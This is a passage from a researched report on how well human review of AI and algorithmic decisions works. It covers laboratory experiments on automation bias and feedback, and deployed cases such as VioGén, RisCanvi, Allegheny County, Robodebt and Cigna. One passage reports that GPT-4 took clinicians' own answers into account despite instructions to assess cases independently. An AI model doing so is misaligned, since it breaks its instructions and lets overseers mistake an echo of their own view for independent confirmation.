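The March experiment also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed this teacher 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The evidence for this effect is borderline, since it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The effect also wasn't specific to AI, because it was no smaller when the scores came from consultants instead of the algorithm.

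In February 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, and the pattern reversed. Only 4.8% followed the algorithm, compared with 8.6% of the consultants, and the civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher if she had a Moroccan surname. The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, and it fits the finding that civil servants who hadn't previously known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly more reluctant than the consultants to follow the algorithm. But this experiment changed both the participants' profession and the political context, so it can't separate their effects.

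The researchers report no automation bias in any of the three experiments. This finding is narrow because they compared trust in an algorithm with trust in human experts, and they put contradictory evidence right next to the score. A recruiter who has to open a file to find such evidence may behave differently. Ignoring the score also wasn't necessarily good oversight, because if it really was 95% accurate, most participants were probably overriding a correct prediction.

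### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of the experiments resemble human-in-the-loop systems.

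The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
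| The same, for creating content such as text or images | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite this literature because, as the top two rows show, the result depends on the comparison. A hospital that compares doctors with and without AI will usually find that AI helps, but a regulator who asks whether the doctor improves on the AI may find in the same data that the doctor does not. The bottom row matters most for oversight because it uses the AI alone as the comparison. When the AI was better than the people, involving them made the results worse on average.

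Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would mean that the people best able to oversee a system are those who need its advice least.

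Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages aren't a reliable basis for predicting what will happen with any particular system. They also measure overall performance, which can hide a valuable trade-off. For example, a doctor may make an excellent AI slightly less accurate overall but prevent a few of its most dangerous mistakes.

### Larger and more recent experiments

Most trials with doctors have shown the same pattern. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a large language model, scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

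Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a much larger benefit. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

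The published counts also show how well the same physicians oversaw the AI. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, a detection rate of 34%. In the 644 decisions where the AI was right, they ended up with a wrong answer 67 times, usually because they kept their own, which amounts to a false override rate of 10.4%. To match this AI's accuracy, they needed to be seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one, but they were only about three times as likely. The AI improved the physicians' accuracy, but their final error rate was still 17.4%, so they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every AI answer.

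*What is Human in Judgment?* compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups also made false overrides, rejecting correct advice, significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A rule that warns overseers only about automation bias would therefore not address the more common mistake in that setting.

Outside medicine, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors themselves. How many errors people caught depended greatly on the kind of error:

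- They caught 82% of spelling mistakes and invented figures.
- They caught about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category.
- They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies account for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it. Someone who lacks the relevant knowledge can miss real errors and also see errors where there are none. A single detection rate for a system may hide how much detection depends on what the reviewer knows. For example, a recruiter might reliably notice that a CV tool has misread a date but almost never notice that it undervalues a foreign qualification.

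Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected correct figures more often.

### Explanations and feedback

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output. Experiments on explanations, the obvious way to help them, have had discouraging results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

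Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

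It is less clear that the reasoning helped them catch errors. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, roughly as often as radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), so part of the benefit may have come from better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when they saw the list of possible diagnoses, which resembles how doctors normally think. They followed a wrong leading diagnosis 63–80% of the time.

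Citations can mislead people in a similar way. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians sometimes started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 such cases when none of the cited sources seemed to them to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when a source did. These numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the sources themselves, some may have read a source generously because they already found the AI's answer convincing. Still, the result suggests that supporting evidence makes people more willing to accept advice, whether it's right or wrong.

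Feedback looks more promising than explanations. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment that Walter ran with Biermann and Horton. Explaining how a biased algorithm worked helped more participants recognise the bias, but didn't improve their decisions on average. Giving participants feedback on their past decisions improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions.

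Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked which experiments in the 74 papers analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each case. Only ten papers included such experiments. When participants got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the combination tended to do better (g = +0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the experiments might explain this.

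Feedback is also hard to provide where the law puts the most emphasis on oversight. A radiologist can often learn from a later scan whether there was a bleed, but the supermarket chain never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done as store manager. Its recruiters could therefore get reliable feedback only on the people they hired.

### Warnings, responsibility and effort

*Check the box!* reports a recruitment experiment on two measures that an employer could adopt immediately. Its 93 participants, mostly students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two unsuitable applicants and underrated a good one. Some participants read a warning that such systems make errors and were told to check all relevant information. Others read that the GDPR obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for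 the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

The warning made people check more. In the first task, they opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. They also rated their decisions more highly, but they didn't choose significantly more of the right applicants. Stressing responsibility changed neither the checking nor the choices. The task was fairly easy. Every group chose more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there wasn't much room for improvement. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, which suggests that checking is useful even though this warning didn't produce enough of it.

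This is a problem for the weaker reading of the AI Act's provision on automation bias, under which providers only have to make overseers aware of the bias. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also received an explicit warning, but they didn't follow the discriminatory AI any less than the fair one.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, offering half of the participants a chance to win a bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect, perhaps because the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the top 10%. Participants who had the extra work of supplying the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections than those who only had to mark it as wrong. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. An employer that requires a written reason for every override should expect both effects. Whether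 that is an improvement depends on the break-even condition, but for a very accurate system, fewer overrides of every kind might well reduce mistakes.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If an AI's answer anchors people's judgment, it seems sensible to make them commit to their own answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 American clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some clinicians consulted the AI from the start, while others wrote down their own assessment before seeing the AI's.

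Clinicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85% and those who decided before seeing it scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians without the AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's output first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

This is evidence against the idea that deciding first is generally better, but it is little evidence about whether people catch errors. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who saw its advice early usually saw good advice, and the researchers didn't plant any bad advice. They also noticed that when clinicians entered their own answers along with the case, the AI appeared to take those answers into account, despite instructions to analyse the case by itself first. A clinician could then mistake the AI's repetition of their own opinion for independent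 confirmation.

Deciding before seeing an AI's answer doesn't prevent people from deferring to it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, but they abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. An initial answer may be more useful as a record, because it lets an organisation see when the AI changed someone's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

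### A second reviewer

The case for a second reviewer rests mainly on evidence about combining independent opinions. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several people and several AI models were the most accurate, because people and AI tend to make different errors that cancel out. But the analysis pooled diagnoses, whereas a second reviewer at work usually sees the AI's output and may also know what the first reviewer decided.

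The effect of a second reviewer also depends on whose agreement is needed. Suppose two recruiters independently check the CV tool's 1,000 results, and each catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 4% of correct results.

- **Either recruiter can change a result.** Together they catch 64% of the errors but wrongly change 7.8% of the correct results. The total rises from 50 mistakes to about 92.
- **Both must agree to change a result.** They catch only 16% of the errors but wrongly change just 0.16% of the correct results. The total falls to about 44.

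So two mediocre reviewers can improve on a good system, but only under the stricter rule. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because the same score or explanation can mislead them both.

Under the AI Act's two-person check on biometric identification, either person can stop a match by refusing to confirm it. This makes sense if a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed match, but it would make less sense for a tool whose false alarms and misses do similar harm.

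### Why results may differ outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments were short. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis was a single session with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. People might do better at work as they learn where the system fails, or worse as they become bored or complacent. Experiments this short can't show which effect would be larger after a year.

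The stakes were also small or imaginary, since no applicant lost a job and no patient went untreated. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks, while the other four all used experts on tasks that suited them. Some automation bias in experiments may therefore be indifference. But experts can show automation bias too, as the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found, and real recruiters can also be indifferent.

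Experimenters usually need many errors to measure human review in a short session. The advice was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases in the mammogram experiment, and in four of the seven that Beck and colleagues scored. Such high rates make human review look more useful than it would be with a better system. Beck and colleagues' participants judged about 67% of the figures correctly, compared with the 43% they would have achieved by accepting everything. If people judged right and wrong outputs equally well, at 67%, reviewing a system with a 5% error rate would raise its error rate to 33%. In practice, people who rarely see an error would probably override less often, which would reduce false overrides, but they may also stop looking for errors. Laboratory figures for d and f therefore can't be assumed to hold in a workplace.

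Many of the AI systems are also out of date. The Joint Research Centre used simple statistical models trained on 528 people, three of the medical trials used versions of GPT-4, and Vaccaro and colleagues' literature search ended in June 2023. Chanda and colleagues' physicians worked with Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model. With the same search tools, GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. To match that accuracy when reviewing GPT-5's answers, a physician would need to be about 13 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. Newer models also make fewer of the obvious errors that Beck and colleagues' participants usually caught, so a larger share of the remaining errors may take expertise to notice.

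## What has human review achieved in deployed systems?

Organisations that use AI seldom know what share of errors their overseers detect, because they seldom find out which outputs were wrong. They can more easily count how often people change an output. This override rate includes both changes that correct errors and changes that introduce them. Published override rates are mostly low.

### Spain's risk scores

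Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man who has abused his partner is to do so again. An officer fills in a questionnaire when the woman reports him, and the program assigns one of five risk levels, each with its own protection measures. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) reports that officers may raise the level but never lower it, and that they must justify any change in an extra report. They change about 5% of scores.

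That figure is widely repeated but may rest on little evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. An outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same number, but The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the auditors had limited data. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials have since also put acceptance at about 95%, which makes the figure more credible.

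The Star also reports that about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score reported further harm. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score.

If most women receive low scores, many of the killings will follow low scores even if the system predicts fairly well. The 55 cases therefore do not show on their own that officers should have overridden the scores. To judge the officers, we would need to know how many of the 55 files contained a warning sign that the questionnaire missed and an officer could have noticed.

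Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to inform decisions on temporary release and parole. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter their findings, and about 100 "validators" decide whether the resulting risk level fits. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan official says the validators' decision matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. This is the official's estimate rather than a published statistic, and it leaves out the human judgment that goes into the score, since psychologists and social workers assess the prisoner before the program calculates it.

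### Rubber-stamping or a good system?

An override rate of 5% could mean that reviewers approve nearly everything unread, or that the system is nearly always right. The quantities from the break-even calculation help to separate these explanations. If p is the system's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false override rate, the override rate r is

r = pd + (1 − p)f

Since f can't be negative, d can be at most r / p. Reviewers who change 5% of outputs could be catching every error if 5% of the outputs are wrong. If 20% are wrong, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors, and fewer if some of the outputs they change were correct.

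An official 2014 report found that RisCanvi had rated 77% of prisoners who later reoffended as medium or high risk and 57% of those who did not as low risk. About 82% of the prisoners it rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. These figures imply that roughly 11% of prisoners reoffended and roughly 41% of the ratings turned out wrong. Validators who changed 5% of ratings could have corrected at most about an eighth of the wrong ones.

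This is weaker evidence against human review than it seems. The official's estimate and the 2014 report concern different versions of the tool, and a medium-risk rating isn't necessarily wrong just because the prisoner doesn't reoffend. Some of the cases counted as errors had outcomes that no validator could have foreseen.

There is also some evidence that it is reasonable to agree with RisCanvi fairly often. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) found that advice from a machine-learning version improved the predictions of every group they tested, including professionals who use RisCanvi. One of the researchers helped create RisCanvi, so the study isn't fully independent.

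A 2024 audit by the data firm Dribia was less favourable. Martínez Cristóbal reports that the full version missed 72% of the prisoners who later reoffended violently, because the administration had set its thresholds to avoid false alarms. He also says the audit found discriminatory bias, but Euronews (2024) reports that Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality.

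Better data would help explain the 95% figure. A prison service could ask experienced staff who can't see the score to assess a random sample of prisoners. It could then compare how often validators changed ratings that differed from the staff's assessments with how often they changed ratings that matched. If the two rates were the same, the overrides would be no better than chance. Time stamps and records of which files validators opened would show whether they examined a case before agreeing with the rating.

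### Poland's job centres

Staff at Polish job centres probably rubber-stamped the results of a scoring system that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. Early figures showed that staff overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, and the rate later remained below 4%. Yet 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted to change it, so staff are unlikely to have agreed with 96% of the results on the merits. They feared punishment and mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail.

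The official rate still understates their influence, because some caseworkers changed the answers they entered until the computer produced the group they wanted, which left no override on record. Some offices treated the computer as the final authority, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how staff oversaw the system, so the psychology of over-reliance explains only part of what happened.

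Better review could not have fixed the policy. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others, largely to divide a limited budget. A caseworker could move an applicant to another group, but couldn't add to the very limited help that job centres offered the third group. The government decided to scrap the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified what data the system used.

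### American judges

Overriding an algorithm often isn't necessarily better. Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. The formula can be as simple as the one Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, which added up points for yes-or-no questions and classed totals of 0–5 as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*.

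Green (2022) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that judges in several places often detain defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In those courts, human discretion added bias beyond any already in the score.

It is hard to tell whether such overrides are mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods to deal with this problem and applied them to one US city's bail decisions between October 2016 and March 2020 (dates from NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*). When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it, and most chose no better than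 at random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

The law required these judges to consider only what bears on the risk of misconduct, so the argument that bail involves more than prediction is a weak defence of their decisions. The more useful finding is that 10% of the judges succeeded. An average across all judges would have hidden this, and a court that could identify the successful judges might learn what they notice.

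Public pressure doesn't seem to produce more judges like them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the judges went back to their earlier behaviour soon after the vote.

A judge who agrees with a risk score may be deferring to it or exercising good judgment, but may also be citing it to support a decision already made. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large criminal courts described citing scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Such decisions would count as following the algorithm when measuring override rates, even though the score may not have influenced them.

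### Allegheny County's call screeners

The best field evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has scored most reports from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's earlier contact with public services. If the predicted risk that a child will later enter care scores 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

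For some time the program miscalculated certain inputs, often by recording a family's history as zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high without knowing it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

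The workers used the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but afterward it chose more of the high-scoring ones. The chance of investigation for reports that warranted the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also noticed when the tool was wrong, at least when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher true score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited these families agreed with the workers, opening a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and for 15% of the rest.

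Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory label and 57% of those given the label by mistake. So they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, but also up to 34% of the correct ones, which isn't very selective. Some of the families investigated after a mistaken label may have needed an investigation for reasons the score didn't capture.

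De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the workers mainly against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction, and the errors were mostly small. But unlike participants in most laboratory experiments, the workers were trained staff handling real reports of abuse, and they did not know that anyone would study their response to a fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The workers had heard the call and could open the underlying records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned the job before the program existed. New staff who have always worked with a score may not do as well, since, as Bainbridge feared, people can lose skills they no longer practise.

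Whether human review reduced racial disparities depends on what it is compared with. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's launch and found no significant change in the gap between Black and white children. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates, which the workers reduced to 9%. Together, the results suggest that the workers kept the tool from widening the existing gap but did not close it.

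### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Cigna

When automated decisions cause mass harm, critics often say that a human should have been involved. We can test this claim by examining what any reviewers lacked. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask whether reviewers have real options, enough data and enough time, and what accountability comes with their decisions. The rule itself may also have been at fault, in which case a diligent reviewer would still have applied it.

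**Robodebt** was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. A student might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose the job and claim benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income for those months. The scheme would average the earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year and treat the student as having hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits.

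Officers had previously investigated such mismatches, often by contacting employers. Under the automated scheme, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, and if they didn't, the system could calculate a debt from the average without anyone checking it. Interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

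Removing the officers made the scheme fast enough to do harm on this scale. But the averaging was also unlawful, and the Royal Commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about this before the launch. An officer who checked the arithmetic in every case would have confirmed thousands of unlawful debts. Some staff did see the problem, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who repeatedly warned senior managers that the scheme was raising false debts but had no power to stop it.

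**The Dutch childcare benefits scandal** involved people at almost every stage. The tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. From 2013 it used a risk model, which counted foreign nationality against parents, to help select applications for inspection. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that these officials received no information about why the model had selected a family.

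The human reviewer in this case had no information about the score. An explanation might have exposed the use of nationality, but it wouldn't have prevented the worst financial harm, which came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parent who received €10,000 and couldn't prove payment of a €500 contribution could have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax administration, wrote in an internal memo that the administration had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice.

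Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, did little to check the claim denials its software proposed. The software compared each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covered the test or treatment, and grouped the mismatches for denial. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving batches of 50 denials without opening the patients' files.

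Cigna replied that the process simply matched codes without using AI, sped up payment, and denied nobody care because it took place after treatment. Its point about the technology is fair, but it doesn't address whether the doctors' review was adequate. The doctors had the training and formal authority to approve a claim, and lacked only the patient's file and the time to review it. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over the practice to proceed.

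### Was too little human involvement the cause?

The table sorts the causes in each case, along with the automatic suspensions that led to Uber's Dutch fine in 2026.

| Case | No human | No time or information | No authority | Beyond any reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes, for many debts | Officials no longer gathered payslips | Staff who objected couldn't stop it | Averaging was unlawful |
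| Dutch childcare benefits | No | Officials didn't know why the model chose a family | An internal legal warning had no effect | All-or-nothing repayment |
| Cigna | No | About 1.2 seconds, without the patient's file | Doctors had it formally | Little |
| Uber's automatic suspensions | Yes | – | – | Little, if reviewers could have heard the drivers |

Competent reviewers with the full file, enough time and the power to change individual decisions might have prevented most of the wrongful denials at Cigna, so the claim that too little human involvement caused the harm is strongest there. In Australia, reviewers who asked for payslips would have cleared many people, but would also have eliminated the savings that were the reason for the scheme. In the Netherlands, reviewers could have cleared parents of fraud but would still have had to send many of them ruinous bills.

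The claim is therefore right about how some of these harms reached people, but weaker on why they began. Senior people chose to remove the reviewers, give them one second per case, or keep a rule after someone had explained what was wrong with it. Restoring a human reviewer at the end of the process would have reversed only some of those choices. These cases are also famous disasters, so they can't show how often oversight fails in ordinary use.

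Incident databases don't provide that frequency because their categories don't fit the question. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, for example, classifies reported incidents by type of harm, intent, whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, and whether it happened before or after deployment. It has a category for over-reliance but doesn't record whether a reviewer existed or had time, information and authority. People whose claims are rejected also can't report an incident if they never learn that software was involved. A rising count could reflect more use of AI or more press coverage as easily as worse oversight.

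In Catalonia's prisons, 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 (79%) had no valid risk assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Either staff had not done one or it had expired. This would be strong evidence of missing oversight if most other prisoners had a current assessment, but if 79% of them lacked one too, it would show only that the prisons were behind on assessments.

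In March 2024, a prisoner at Mas d'Enric killed a cook who worked there. Catalan News' *Mas d'Enric prison broke recidivism protocol for inmate who killed staff member* reports that staff had assessed him with RisCanvi 14 times since 2016, but did not reassess him after he punched another inmate in October 2023, even though the protocol required it. Nobody can know whether a new assessment would have changed his rating or where he worked.

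Elsewhere in Spain, prisons still use a formula from 1993 to help decide on temporary release. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that the formula's designers studied nearly 1,500 prisoners, a third of whom had absconded while on release, and that being foreign counts as a risk factor. A prison board can disregard the result in an individual case, but it can't correct the formula itself, which may be out of date for all prisoners.

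Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) responds to problems of this kind by recommending that states prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. The Allegheny results are a reason to hesitate over a ban that broad, because a risk score and experienced staff there seem to have directed investigations to more of the families who needed help. But Amnesty's position is stronger where the rule or the data are at fault, since more review would not fix either.

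### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system does harm, the blame often falls on the person closest to the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, Elish argues, a human operator with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

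Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. It was the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. The three companies behind the technology immediately blamed the people who had used it. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

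Green accepts that the detective had done a poor job. A match is only a lead, and this one was clearly wrong. But the department's leaders, not the detective, had chosen the system. They had adopted it over local opposition, although such technology was known to be less accurate on Black faces and Detroit's population is largely Black. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. That is 24 wrong matches for every right one, so the people who bought the system could have predicted that its users would sooner or later act on a wrong match.

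Green reviewed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that these policies encourage this shifting of blame. An agency can praise an algorithm as more objective than its staff and, when someone objects, point out that the staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service did both, promoting its algorithm's precision while calling it only a "second opinion". Green would instead require agencies to justify the algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

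The Detroit detective was punished for accepting the machine's answer, but Martínez Cristóbal describes the opposite incentive in Spain. An official there can blame the protocol if following the score turns out to be wrong, but is solely responsible if departing from it does. This would give officials good reason to accept the score. He argues this from legal and organisational research rather than from a count of disciplinary cases.

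## What makes oversight effective, and how can it be tested?

Blaming an overseer for a mistake is fair only if that person could have prevented it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, and all four make that person an effective overseer.

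### How each condition can fail by itself

Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her managers about Robodebt, met every condition except power. Sterz and colleagues give other examples of overseers who lack power, such as those whose stop button doesn't work or whose workplace ignores them by default. How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its output and report the problem to the provider.

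Overseers may have the power to overrule a system but lack the knowledge to judge when they should. Courts in the Basque Country use a score for the risk of severe partner violence, and judges there reportedly often had too little training to interpret it, according to the EDPS. A judge can disregard the score, but even an attentive and conscientious judge can't recognise a misleading score without knowing what it measures. Overseers need enough knowledge, though not perfect knowledge, of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what their own intervention would change.

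Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. A radiologist at the end of a 24-hour shift may have the right images, full authority over the report and a strong desire to get it right, but be too tired to concentrate. Boredom can have the same effect on someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars that almost never need help. The EDPS reports that in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. That could be a failure of self-control or of intentions. Investigators also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention.

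A capable overseer may still lack the right intentions. The recruiter at the supermarket chain may be free to add applicants to the shortlist, know that the CV tool marks down career breaks, and be alert. But if the chain judges recruiters by how fast they fill vacancies, the recruiter may still leave the shortlist unchanged. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in an HR manager who has to prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who weren't willing to challenge their employer's guidelines, seem to have had much the same problem.

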